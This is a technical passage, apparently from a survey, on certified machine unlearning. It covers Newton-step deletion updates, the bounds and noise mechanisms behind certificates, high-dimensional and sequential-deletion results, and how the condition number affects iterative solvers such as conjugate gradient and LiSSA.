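A data holder can compute this before seeing any data. Once the request is known, a second bound is available:

‖v‖ ≤ γ · ‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖

Here X is the matrix with one retained input per row, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. This data-dependent bound is never larger than the worst-case one, because a matrix with n − 1 rows of length at most 1 cannot stretch a vector by more than √(n−1).

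The data-dependent bound is usually much smaller than the worst-case bound, which allows for every retained input pointing along the step. If the inputs were spread evenly over 784 directions, the product ‖X‖·‖Xs‖ would be 784 times smaller. The data-dependent bound also scales with the square of the step's actual length, so an example whose step is a tenth of the worst-case length has at most a hundredth of the worst-case bound.

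### A worked budget

For logistic regression, Guo and colleagues use γ = 1/4 and C = 1. With λ = 0.01 and n − 1 = 10,000, the worst-case residual is

4 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.0001 × 10,000) = 1

The smallest curvature of the summed loss is λ(n−1) = 100, so the parameter gap is at most 1/100 = 0.01.

Suppose the data holder trained with σ = 10 and wants ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴. Then c is about 4.39 and the budget is 10/4.39, or about 2.28. This budget covers two worst-case deletions, and a third requires retraining.

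Deleting both examples in one batch would exceed the limit. The worst-case bound for a batch of m examples is 4γm²C²/(λ²(n−m)), or about 4 for m = 2, compared with a total of about 2 for two separate deletions. The batch step is less accurate because it uses a single Hessian, computed at the starting weights, for the whole update.

A data holder can remove some of the slack in the worst-case bound analytically. The bound applies the largest change in the Hessian to the whole step, but the change builds up gradually from zero, and averaging it over the step halves the bound. The value γ = 1/4 is also larger than necessary, because the second derivative of the logistic loss never changes faster than 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. With both corrections, each deletion contributes about 0.19 instead of 1, and 11 deletions fit within the same budget. The data-dependent bound shrinks by the same factor.

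### Noise on the finished weights

Sekhari and colleagues leave the training loss alone. After the Newton step, they add an independent normal draw to every weight, with standard deviation

(bound on the parameter gap / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For a gap of 0.01 with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.043 per weight. A logistic regression on the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has 784 weights, so the noise vector typically has length 0.043 × √784, or about 1.2, which is about 120 times the gap. Because the gap could lie in any direction, every weight gets the full amount of noise, and the total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. With a million weights and the same gap, it would be about 43.

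In this example, the deletion moves the minimum by at most 0.02, so the noise is about 60 times longer than that shift. If the data holder skipped the Newton step and released the original weights with enough noise to hide a gap of 0.02, the noise would have length 2.4, so the Newton step only halves the noise under the worst-case bound.

The Newton update's advantage over no update grows with the size of the dataset. With the update, the gap scales as m²/n², so the length of the noise scales as √d·m²/n² for a model with d weights. If the noise length is held constant, m can grow as n/d^¼. Without an update, the gap scales as m/n and the noise length as √d·m/n, so m can grow only as n/√d. This is why certified unlearning has a larger deletion capacity than differential privacy.

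Another way to reduce the noise is to take more than one Newton step before adding it. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* shows that each further step squares the remaining distance and multiplies it by a constant, M/(2μ) in the notation used here. In the example M is 0.25 and μ is 0.01, so the constant is 12.5. A second step reduces the guaranteed gap from 0.01 to 0.00125, and the length of the noise from 1.2 to about 0.15. A third step reduces the noise to about 0.002. With enough steps, this method amounts to retraining from a good starting point. Each step needs a new gradient and Hessian on the retained set, so a data holder who has followed Sekhari and colleagues in discarding the training data cannot use it.

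Adding noise to the loss moves the weights least in steep directions, where movement increases the loss most. The worst-case numbers don't reflect this advantage. On a quadratic loss, adding a linear term bᵀw moves the minimum by −H⁻¹b, which is small in steep directions and large in flat ones. Noise added directly to the trained weights is equally large in all directions.

In the bowl with curvatures 10 and 1, both methods need noise with about the same standard deviation, k, to hide the same residual, because the smallest curvature is 1. Tilting the loss raises the expected loss by ½k²(1/10 + 1) = 0.55k². Adding noise to the weights raises it by ½k²(10 + 1) = 5.5k², ten times as much. But the tilt reduces the model's accuracy from the start, even if nobody ever requests a deletion, while noise doesn't have to be added to the weights until someone does.

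### How the budget works on real data

Guo and colleagues first tested their method on logistic regression that separates MNIST's handwritten 3s from its 8s. They compared both bounds with the true residual as they deleted more examples, either singly or in batches of ten. The worst-case bounds were several orders of magnitude larger than the data-dependent ones, so using the data-dependent bound allows several orders of magnitude more deletions before retraining. But even the data-dependent bounds were far above the true residual. Most of the noise in a certified model therefore covers error that the proof cannot rule out but that does not occur.

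Some deletions used much more of the budget than others. Oddly shaped digits produced the longest Newton steps and typical digits the shortest. Deleting a person's data therefore uses more of the budget when that data is unusual.

Stronger regularisation and a larger σ both allow more deletions before retraining, but both reduce accuracy if taken too far. Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off on a million images from LSUN, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of scene. A network trained on public images turned each photograph into a list of features, and only the linear classifier applied to those features was trained on the private data. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, accuracy fell from 88.6 per cent for an ordinary model to 83.3 per cent for one that could handle over 10,000 deletions before retraining.

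They also timed a single removal against retraining on four tasks, including judging whether film reviews are positive (SST) and reading house numbers in street photographs (SVHN).

| Task | One removal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| LSUN | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
| SST | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| SVHN | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

At these speeds, 10,000 separate removals from the LSUN classifier take about 80 minutes, while 10,000 retrainings take two weeks. But a data holder who can collect a day's requests and retrain once overnight needs only two minutes of computing, so has little reason to give up five percentage points of accuracy.

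The saving on SVHN is larger because retraining there includes the network that extracts the features. With no public network available, Guo and colleagues trained one on the private data with differential privacy and applied certified removal only to the final linear layer. The ε of the whole system is the sum of the ε values for the two parts. At a total ε of about 0.1, with support for ten removals, the combination reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 22.7 per cent for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. The Newton step updates only the final layer, and certifying updates to the other layers requires different methods.

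### Correcting features and labels

Sometimes the data holder needs to delete only part of an example, such as a phone number that appears in hundreds of emails. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to this case by treating the correction as removing the original examples and adding edited copies. The update then uses the difference between the two versions' gradients, which is small if the edit is small. The bound on the residual grows with the square of the number of affected examples times the total size of the edits, and the random tilt hides the residual as before.

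The bound has no term for the error from using the wrong Hessian. Editing an input changes the curvature of its loss as well as the gradient, so a data holder who reuses the Hessian of the uncorrected data must add to the bound the error derived earlier for the influence step.

Warnecke and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression models for spam, Android malware, income and diabetes data, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The certified models' accuracy stayed close to that of retrained models for up to about 60 changed features. Beyond that, accuracy fell moderately on the income and diabetes data, which have at most 81 features, and steeply on the spam and malware data, which have thousands. On the malware data, the update took 0.63 seconds and retraining took 6.82 seconds.

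These accuracies may be too favourable. To set the noise, Warnecke and colleagues estimated the largest residual from 100 random combinations of features instead of using the theorem. A combination outside the sample could leave a larger residual, and the certificate would not cover it.

### Fitting the noise to the retained set

Sekhari and colleagues add enough noise to cover every dataset that satisfies the assumptions, including ones much worse than the dataset at hand. Heinzler and colleagues show that this is unnecessary. A certificate compares unlearning with retraining on the same retained set, so the noise only has to hide the effect of forget sets that could have been added to that retained set. They call the largest such effect the retain sensitivity.

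Suppose, for example, that we compute the median of values between 0 and 100. If the retained values are 10, 49, 50, 51 and 90, their median is 50. Adding any two values moves it no further than 49 or 51, so the retain sensitivity for two deletions is 1. But if the retained values are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, adding two more values of 100 moves the median from 0 to 100. Noise that covers every possible dataset must therefore be large enough to mask a change of 100, even for the first set of retained values, where the median can change by at most 1.

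Differential privacy does not allow this reduction in noise, because if two neighbouring datasets required different amounts, the amount could reveal which one the data holder had used. In unlearning, both sides of the comparison have the same retained set, so a noise level computed from that set is the same for both.

For the Newton step, the error bound and the noise both shrink by the cube of the ratio of the retained set's smallest curvature to the regulariser's. In the logistic regression example, if the retained set had a curvature of at least 0.05 per example instead of 0.01, the noise would shrink by a factor of 125, from a length of 1.2 to about 0.01.

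Heinzler and colleagues tested this on MNIST, reduced to between 15 and 50 features. With weak regularisation, models with the conventional amount of noise had close to chance accuracy, while those with noise fitted to the retained set could approach the accuracy of retraining. The method fails when the loss on the retained set is nearly flat in some direction. In one test of a related algorithm that takes gradient steps instead of a Newton step, a squared-error loss on 50 features with weak regularisation had so little curvature that even 1,000 steps did not restore accuracy.

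The saving also applies to models already made differentially private by Gaussian noise. If the retain sensitivity is 1 per cent of the worst-case sensitivity, a model with ε = 1 for one example satisfies certified unlearning of ten examples with ε = 0.1, without any update.

To use these results, the data holder must keep the retained set and find its smallest curvature over all permitted weights. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to find this minimum efficiently. They also point out that the noise level depends on the retained records, so the certificate does not protect the people whose data remains.

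The noise could also be fitted to the forget set, since most examples have little influence, but retraining without those examples gives no way to compute the same noise level. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) changes the definition so that the unlearned and retrained models both use the noise level set by the request. That level then reveals how influential the deleted example was, though not whether it was in the training data. Rounding the noise to a few fixed levels reveals less but requires more noise. Guo and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they choose σ before any request arrives, but when their budget runs out still depends on which examples people delete.

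### The best accuracy a certificate allows

Better bounds reduce the noise, but they cannot reduce the loss of accuracy to zero. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, by Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, establishes how much of the loss is unavoidable. The measure is excess test loss, meaning how much worse the unlearned model does on new data than the best possible model. For strongly convex, smooth losses, the smallest excess any certified method can guarantee is of order

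1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2))

up to a factor of the condition number. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from n examples. The second is the cost of deletion.

Part of the error that deletion adds comes from losing useful data. Sekhari and colleagues consider estimating the average of fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, when everyone who asks for deletion holds a 1. The average of the remaining flips falls by about m/(2n), which adds an error of order (m/n)² for a squared loss. Retraining has this error too, because it gives the correct answer for the remaining data. The formula covers the worst choice of forget set. If the deleted examples were a random sample, retraining would have the same accuracy as ordinary training on n − m examples.

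The proof of the lower bound shows that an unlearning method can gain little by secretly using the deleted data. Regehr and colleagues consider datasets in which most examples are zero and a small fraction all equal some vector, whose direction differs from one dataset to another. Deleting all the non-zero examples leaves the same retained set of zeros in every case. The certificate then requires the unlearned model to look much like one trained on zeros alone, regardless of the original direction. The reference distribution must therefore give each direction a probability of at least roughly e^(−ε). Because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, the method can distinguish only about e^ε directions, while the number of well-separated directions grows exponentially with d.

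As a result, the deleted data can improve accuracy substantially only if ε is larger than about d. For a model with 784 weights, ε would have to be in the hundreds. Regehr and colleagues construct an algorithm that achieves this improvement, but with high probability it returns a point very close to the original model, so its certificate offers little protection. At any ε that offers real protection, retraining from scratch is essentially as accurate as any certified method can be, so approximate unlearning can save only time. Allowing δ above zero doesn't change the rate, although it often helps a great deal in differential privacy.

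The table compares the rates with δ = 0. The last column uses n = 10,000, m = 100, d = 784 and ε = 1, and leaves out all constants, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Method | Excess test loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, no update | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 61 |
| Newton step with noise | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.0063 |
| Retraining | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.0002 |
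| Best possible | 1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.0002 |

Sekhari and colleagues' original rate for the Newton step had a term of order m/n in place of 1/n + (m/n)². Even with the better rate, nearly all the excess in the example comes from the noise. The noise term grows with the fourth power of m, so it falls quickly with fewer deletions. Below about 36 deletions, it is smaller than the ordinary learning error, and the Newton step is about as accurate as retraining.

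Regehr and colleagues let the unlearning method keep all the training data and make a full pass over it for each request. They leave open whether a method with limited storage or computing time could reach the same accuracy.

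## When parameters are many or deletions keep coming

The bounds described so far work best when a model has far more training examples than weights and only a few examples are deleted. Many models don't meet these conditions. A film-review classifier with one weight per word can have 12,610 weights and only 25,000 training reviews, and people may keep requesting deletions for as long as the model is in use.

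### Why the classical bounds need more examples than weights

*Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the smallest curvature, μ. The theorem of Sekhari and colleagues requires μ to be a lower bound on the curvature of each example's loss. In logistic regression and similar models, the data part of that loss has the Hessian c·xxᵀ, so it curves only along the input x. In every other direction, the only curvature comes from the example's share of the penalty, which is of order λ/n.

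A data holder could keep μ constant by increasing λ in proportion to n. This does little harm when the number of weights d is small, because the curvature from the data grows too. If the inputs have length about 1, the n examples contribute a total curvature of order n, spread over d directions, or about n/d per direction. But when d grows in proportion to n, the curvature per direction stays constant, and a growing λ would outweigh it. So λ has to stay constant as well, and μ is of order 1/n.

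With μ = 1/n, the bound 2MG²m²/(μ³n²) becomes 2MG²m²n, which grows with n. For one deletion from 10,000 examples with M = G = 1, the theorem guarantees only that the parameter gap is below 20,000. Measuring μ on the retained set, as Heinzler and colleagues do, doesn't fix this, because the average curvature there is also of order 1/n.

### What each Newton step gains

The classical derivation allows the Hessians of all retained examples to change by the maximum amount in the same direction. Zou and colleagues analyze random data instead of this worst case. They assume that the inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution, scaled so that each input has length about 1. They also assume that the loss is a convex function of the model's prediction xᵀw, and that the penalty is strongly convex and acts on each weight separately. Further conditions limit how fast the derivatives of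 the loss can grow and how often a response can be large. Linear and logistic regression with a squared penalty meet these conditions. The theorems apply as n and d grow in a fixed ratio.

In this setting, deleting one example moves the minimum by a distance that does not shrink as the dataset grows, because the length of the example's gradient and the summed curvature that divides it are both of order 1. A Newton error proportional to the square of this distance would not shrink either.

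The first Newton step still makes progress because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The curvature of a retained example's loss changes only if the model's prediction for that example changes. The deleted input largely determines the direction of the shift in the weights. Because that input is independent of the retained inputs, a shift of length 1 changes each retained prediction by only about 1/√d. The Hessian changes by a similar amount, and the step misses the retrained weights by about 1/√n.

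The second step starts from there, and its error is at most a constant times the square of its starting distance, or about 1/n. A third step squares the error again, to about 1/n². When m examples are deleted at once, the gap after k steps is at most

(m³/n)^(2^(k−2))

up to logarithmic factors, which is √(m³/n) after one step and m³/n after two. If m grows as fast as n^⅓, the original weights may be too far from the retrained ones for the squaring to begin.

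Zou and colleagues checked these rates in simulated logistic regressions with 904 to 5,705 weights. After one step, the gap for a single deletion shrank as n^(−½), matching the theorem. After two steps it shrank as n^(−1.5), faster than the 1/n they could prove. With n and d fixed, the gap grew roughly as m after one step and m² after two, on both synthetic data and film reviews. The theorem's upper bounds grow faster, as m^1.5 and m³.

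### One step or two

Zou and colleagues conclude that one Newton step is unreliable even for a single deletion, and that two steps are enough. This conclusion depends on their certificate, which sets δ to zero and so allows no exceptions to the e^ε limit, but lets the guarantee fail for a small fraction φ of possible datasets. Without that allowance, the noise would have to cover the worst possible dataset, and the worst case has no finite bound in this setting.

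Normal noise cannot satisfy a certificate with δ = 0, because far enough from the centre the ratio of two shifted normal densities exceeds any limit. Zou and colleagues therefore use a multivariate version of Laplace noise. If Δ is a bound on the parameter gap, the density of a noise vector b is proportional to

exp(−ε‖b‖/Δ)

Moving the centre by at most Δ changes the logarithm of this density by at most ε, as the certificate requires. But the average length of b is dΔ/ε, which grows in proportion to the number of weights d, whereas the length of normal noise grows only with the square root of d.

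They measure accuracy by the generalisation error divergence, which is the average absolute difference between the noisy unlearned model's loss and the retrained model's loss on a new example. The excess test loss that Sekhari and colleagues use is unsuitable here. When d grows in proportion to n, even the retrained model generally stays a fixed distance from the best possible one, so no unlearning method could bring the excess test loss to zero.

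A new input is also nearly perpendicular to the noise, so the noise changes its prediction by about ‖b‖/√d, or √d·Δ/ε. This change vanishes only if Δ shrinks faster than 1/√d. One Newton step gives a Δ of about 1/√n, which is slightly too large, but two steps give about 1/n, which is small enough.

However, Zou and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the error of one step. They rely on simulations rather than a proof to show that the actual error is about as large and that one step therefore fails.

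*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy et al., 2026), which shares Zou and two other authors with the earlier paper, reaches the opposite conclusion. It proves that one step is enough if the certificate suits normal noise. Under its definition, telling the unlearned model from the retrained one must be at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean ε, both with standard deviation 1. Adding normal noise with standard deviation Δ/ε to each weight meets this requirement for any number of weights.

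The table compares the options for n = d = 10,000 and ε = 1, with all constants and logarithmic factors set to 1.

| Update and noise | Gap before noise | Length of noise | Change in a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, Laplace | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Two steps, Laplace | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One step, normal | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under the assumed scaling, predictions typically vary by about 1, so the noise in the first row is large enough to hide that variation. Switching to Gaussian noise helps as much as taking a second step.

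The two definitions of ε are not equivalent. At ε = 1, an investigator who wrongly flags 5 per cent of retrained models can correctly flag up to 26 per cent of unlearned ones under the normal definition, compared with 13.6 per cent under the definition with δ = 0. Matching the two at that point requires a normal ε of about 0.55 and 1.8 times as much noise. This increase is small compared with the factor of 100 in the table, so the argument for normal noise still holds. Normal noise does, however, protect less well against tests that almost never wrongly flag a retrained model. Data holders who accept a positive δ, as Guo and colleagues and Sekhari and colleagues do, already accept this weaker protection and can manage with one step.

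Pandey and colleagues compared Laplace and normal noise after a single step, using logistic regression with equal numbers of examples and weights, from 500 to 5,000. As the models grew, the divergence in test loss stayed flat with Laplace noise, but with normal noise it fell roughly as d^(−½), as they had proved. The choice of noise made little difference for a model with 784 weights and 1,200 handwritten digits, but normal noise was clearly better for one with 3,161 weights and 1,579 film reviews.

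Their theorem allows just under n^¼ simultaneous deletions, or about 10 when n is 10,000. The older rate of n/d^¼ would allow 1,000 for a model with as many weights as examples, but it assumes a constant μ, which such a model doesn't have.

Zou and colleagues found that the constants in their theorems can be intractable or too large to use. In their experiments, they instead estimated Δ from 100 random forget sets and scaled the estimate up, which weakens the certificate in the same way as Warnecke and colleagues' sampling. The time saved is also modest. Retraining these convex models with Newton's method took 4 to 20 steps, so stopping after one or two saves roughly 50 to 90 per cent of the computation.

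### How errors pass from one deletion to the next

When deletion requests arrive one at a time, each update starts from the result of the previous one. In Guo and colleagues' scheme, each step uses only the forgotten example's gradient, so earlier residuals remain and add up until the data holder has to retrain. Shang and colleagues instead recompute the gradient of the whole retained set at the current weights. Each Newton step therefore also corrects most of the error left by earlier steps, but the data holder has to keep the retained data.

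If the previous update ended at a distance e from its retrained model, the next one ends at a distance of at most

c + a·e + b·e²

from its own. Here c is the new error from the current deletion, and the other two terms are what remains of the inherited error. Under assumptions close to those of Zou and colleagues, c and a are of order 1/√n and b is roughly constant, again up to logarithmic factors.

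Suppose n = 10,000, c = a = 0.01 and b = 1. The error is at most 0.01 after the first deletion and 0.0102 after the second, and the bound then settles at about 0.01021, however many deletions follow. If the errors added up, the bound after 1,000 deletions would be 10.

This calculation assumes that each update starts from weights without noise. A data holder can do this by publishing a noisy copy and keeping the noise-free original private, which Shang and colleagues call partial unlearning. But no certificate covers the private copy, and anyone who obtained it could look for traces of deleted data. Under perfect unlearning, the data holder may store only the retained data and the published model, so the next update has to start from the noisy weights.

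The inherited error e then includes the full length of the noise. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of 10,000 weights has length 1, so b·e² is also 1 and the bound no longer shows any progress. Gradient methods have a similar problem. Descent-to-Delete, for example, needs more iterations as requests accumulate if it keeps no hidden state, according to *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026).

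### Certifying one release or all of them

A sequence of deletions produces a sequence of published models. Pointwise certification requires each published model, taken alone, to be nearly indistinguishable from a retrained model with the same kind of noise. Pathwise certification requires the whole sequence of published models to be nearly indistinguishable from a sequence of retrained models with that noise.

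Pathwise certification is harder because small errors can add up to strong evidence. If the errors in K published models all point in the same direction, averaging the models preserves the error and shrinks the noise by a factor of √K. The noise on each weight must therefore be √K times larger, which is about 17 times for 300 deletions.

Even with a pathwise certificate, the published models hide only what a sequence of retrained models would hide. The model published after the first deletion was still trained on the data removed in the second, so comparing it with the next release can reveal something about the person whose data was removed, even if the data holder retrains each time.

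Shang and colleagues prove how many Newton steps per deletion are enough in each of the four settings. They assume that the number of weights is a fixed fraction, less than one, of the number of examples. The number of deletions K can be as large as any fixed share of the data below 100 per cent. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column shows how much worse the published model's test loss can be than the retrained model's at any point in the sequence.

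| Setting | Newton steps | Gap before noise | Noise per weight | Added test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, pointwise | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Partial, pathwise | 2 | 1/n | √K/n | √K/n^1.5 |
| Perfect, pointwise | 2 | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n^1.5 |
| Perfect, pathwise | 3 | 1/n | √K/n | √K/n^1.5 |

With partial unlearning and pointwise certification, one step leaves a gap of about 1/√n. Adding noise of about that size to each weight hides the gap and changes predictions by only about 1/√n.

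A pathwise certificate requires noise √K times the gap. If K is a fixed fraction of n and the gap is 1/√n, every weight needs noise of constant size, which would ruin the model. A second step reduces the gap to 1/n and the noise to about 1/√n.

Perfect unlearning needs a second step even for pointwise certification, because noise of 1/√n per weight has a constant total length, and the next update would start that far away. The second step reduces the gap to 1/n, which allows noise of 1/n per weight. The total length of the noise is then about 1/√n, which is small enough for the next update to work.

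When perfect unlearning also requires a pathwise certificate, the noise is about 1/√n per weight even though the gap is 1/n, so every update starts a constant distance from its target. The noise points in a random direction and barely changes individual predictions, so the first step cuts the distance to about 1/√n. The second step brings it close to 1/n, and the third brings it below the required tolerance, which is exactly 1/n in this setting.

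These step counts hold with high probability over the data and the noise. After each step, the data holder checks the gradient residual. If the check still fails after the last permitted step, the data holder continues with ordinary gradient descent until it passes. An unlucky dataset therefore makes deletion slower but, unlike in the scheme of Zou and colleagues, does not invalidate the certificate. The certificate covers only the published models, so it does not account for what an observer might learn from how long each deletion took.

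### Why fewer steps can fail

With no steps, the model would never change. For the other three settings, Shang and colleagues construct models for which one fewer step is not enough.

The proof that one Newton step is not enough for partial unlearning with a pathwise certificate uses a squared loss, labels of +1 or −1 chosen by fair coin flips, and a penalty whose curvature varies with the weights. With high probability, the model's predictions miss the labels of at least a quarter of the deleted examples by 1 or more. For each of these examples, a single Newton step misses the retrained weights by at least a constant times 1/√n. The prescribed noise is too small to hide so many errors of this size, so as n grows, an observer of the whole sequence can almost always distinguish it from retraining.

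In the same model, one step is not enough for perfect unlearning with a pointwise certificate, because even the first deletion leaves an error of at least order n^(−¾) with high probability, while the noise on each weight is only about 1/n.

For perfect unlearning with a pathwise certificate, Shang and colleagues set every label to zero, so the retrained weights are all zero. The published weights are then almost pure noise, and each update must move them back to zero. Because the penalty's curvature varies, the error of a Newton step depends on the squares of the noise values. Squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and the construction correlates the inputs so that the squares add up in a single weight. One step leaves an error of order 1/√n, and a second reduces it to order 1/n, which is still more than 26 times the tolerance.

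These proofs apply to the noise levels and tolerances that Shang and colleagues prescribe. In the last case, two steps miss the tolerance by a factor that does not grow with n. A looser tolerance would require more noise, which would put the next starting point farther away. Still, the proof does not rule out another combination of noise and tolerance that saves a step.

### Deletions in practice

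The experiments cover only perfect unlearning. Shang and colleagues trained logistic regression with λ = 0.1 and certified it with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. In one test, they deleted 300 of 1,200 examples one by one from a model with 300 weights.

With pathwise certification, the last update started at an average distance of 2.79 from the retrained weights. The published noise accounts for nearly all of this distance, since its length is about 2.6 by the paper's formula. The first Newton step reduced the distance to 0.116, and it ended at about 0.00002, well below the tolerance of 0.00083. The error had not built up over the preceding 299 deletions.

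In a second test, they deleted a quarter of the examples from datasets of 600 to 4,800. The largest increase in test loss over the sequence of deletions shrank as n^(−1.44) with pointwise certification and as n^(−0.93) with pathwise certification, close to the predicted exponents of −1.5 and −1. Retrained models with the same noise lost about as much accuracy, so the drop in accuracy came mainly from the noise rather than the approximate updates.

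In another test, the inputs varied 1,000 times more in one direction than in the others. With pathwise certification, Newton updates computed by an iterative solver needed about 1/125 as much arithmetic as gradient descent with a line search. Fourteen of the 3,000 deletions still failed the check after three steps and needed the fallback.

### Conditions the theorems depend on

Shang and colleagues fix the order of deletions independently of the data and the published models. In practice, people might ask for deletion because of something a published model revealed about them. *Counterfactual Certification* also excludes such requests, and notes that the usual definition of sequential unlearning is not well posed when they occur.

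The data must also behave like independent random draws. The first Newton step is accurate because a deleted input is nearly perpendicular to the retained ones, which would not be true of a photograph with many near-identical copies in the data. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines a related failure, in which Newton-based certificates lose their approximation guarantee because the deleted examples are not a random sample of the training data. The results on film reviews suggest that the rates can hold when the data depart somewhat from the assumptions, but the proofs do not cover such cases.

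All three sets of theorems concern regularised generalised linear models, in which the loss is a convex function of a weighted sum of the inputs. Because the loss is convex, the data never reduce the curvature that the penalty provides, so the summed loss has a positive minimum curvature at all weights. In a neural network, the curvature from the data can be negative and outweigh the penalty's. A data holder could apply these theorems to only the network's final layer, as Guo and colleagues did with their own results, but the layer's inputs would still have to resemble the random inputs that the theorems assume.

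## What the largest and smallest eigenvalues each control

A Newton step can be accurate even when the largest eigenvalue, β, is large. If the two-weight bowl from the start were a thousand times steeper along w₁, the step would still end exactly at the minimum. Multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies β by 100, but it doesn't move the minimum or change the Newton step.

The Newton bound depends on M, which measures how quickly the curvature changes, and not on β, the largest curvature. The two are easy to confuse because high curvature often comes with curvature that changes quickly. In logistic regression with a fixed penalty, doubling every input multiplies the largest possible curvature of the data term by 4 and M by 8, and the larger M makes the Newton bound much worse.

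The smallest eigenvalue strongly affects the error of a Newton step. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½cw² + 0.1w³. The curvature at the minimum, w = 0, is then c, and the Hessian's Lipschitz constant M is 0.6. A Newton step from w = 0.1 misses the minimum by 0.0003 if c is 10, by 0.003 if c is 1, and by 0.019 if c is 0.1.

Errors in the Hessian also distort the step more in flat directions. If the estimated curvature is 0.05 too high, the step falls 0.5 per cent short where the true curvature is 10, but a third short where it is 0.1. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) shows that when random error in the Hessian is equally large in all directions, the variance it causes in the solution along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is proportional to 1/λ². Even with a perfect Hessian, dividing a small gradient component by a near-zero eigenvalue can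 produce a huge step. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a main obstacle to Newton unlearning in neural networks.

### Step sizes and solvers

The largest eigenvalue, β, matters when the data holder uses gradient descent or an iterative solver instead of inverting the Hessian directly. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) gives the standard argument for gradient descent. On a quadratic loss with step size η, each step multiplies the error along a direction of curvature a by 1 − ηa. If a exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum and land farther away each time. The step size must therefore stay below 2/β.

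Suppose the retained-set Hessian has eigenvalues from 0.1 to 10, a condition number of 100. The error in the steepest direction shrinks only if the step size is less than 0.2. At 0.21, it grows by 10 per cent per step, or about 14,000-fold in 100 steps. But with a step size below 0.2, each step removes less than 2 per cent of the error in the flattest direction.

The best step size is 2/(β + μ), or about 0.198, which shrinks the error in the steepest and flattest directions at the same rate. Each step multiplies the error by 99/101, so shrinking it a thousandfold takes about 345 steps. That many steps are also enough for any loss whose curvature stays between 0.1 and 10.

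Conjugate gradient is a faster way to find the Newton step. It solves the linear system without inverting the Hessian, by multiplying the Hessian by one vector per iteration and choosing the best solution within the span of the directions found so far. If κ is the condition number, the standard bound says that k iterations shrink the error to at most

2 · ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ

times its starting size. With κ = 100 the fraction is 9/11, and about 38 iterations are enough for a thousandfold reduction. The bound weights the error in each direction by the square root of the curvature there. To guarantee the same reduction in ordinary distance, which is what the parameter gap measures, takes up to 50 iterations.

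Conjugate gradient can converge much faster if the eigenvalues form clusters. Suppose that ten eigenvalues are near 10 and all the others lie between 0.1 and 0.2. Ten iterations can handle the large ones, and the rest have a condition number of only 2, so about 15 iterations in total suffice in exact arithmetic. Gradient descent doesn't benefit from the clustering, because even one eigenvalue of 10 limits its step size.

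Shang and colleagues use this solver in their experiments on sequential deletion. They stop it when the remaining error in the linear system is at most μ/8 times the tolerated parameter gap, so the solver adds at most an eighth of the tolerance to the gap. Under their assumptions, the number of iterations per Newton step grows only as a power of log n.

LiSSA, a solver common in research on influence functions, is closer to gradient descent. To solve Hx = v, it starts with y₀ = v and repeats

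yᵢ = v + (I − αH)yᵢ₋₁

until αyᵢ is close to H⁻¹v. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the condition that α times the largest eigenvalue must not exceed 1. With α = 1/β, the error in the flattest direction shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ/β per iteration, which is 0.99 in the example. The review notes that accurate results often take thousands of iterations.

| Steps for a thousandfold reduction | Eigenvalues from 0.1 to 10 | Eigenvalues from 0.001 to 10 |
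|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, or gradient descent with step size 1/β | 690 | 69,000 |
| Gradient descent with the best step size | 345 | 34,500 |
| Conjugate gradient, standard bound | 38 | 380 |

Unlike the accuracy of the Newton step, these counts depend on β and μ only through their ratio. Adding damping τ to the Hessian brings the ratio closer to 1, but the solver then computes a different step than the undamped Newton step.

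The LiSSA figures assume exact products with the full Hessian. In practice, each iteration uses a random batch of examples, and a batch can have much higher curvature than the average. In the earlier one-weight model, nine examples have curvature 1 and one has curvature 11, for an average of 2. Setting α to ½ is ideal for the average. But with one example per batch, an iteration multiplies the error by 0.5 nine times out of ten and by −4.5 the other time. The squared error grows on average by a factor of 2.25 per iteration, so the method diverges. Batches of three reduce the factor to 0.75.

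*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows this failure in theory and experiments, and derives suitable settings from the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) and largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The Gauss–Newton Hessian is the part of the Hessian that remains when one treats the model's outputs as linear in its weights, and it has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

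### What a parameter gap or added noise costs

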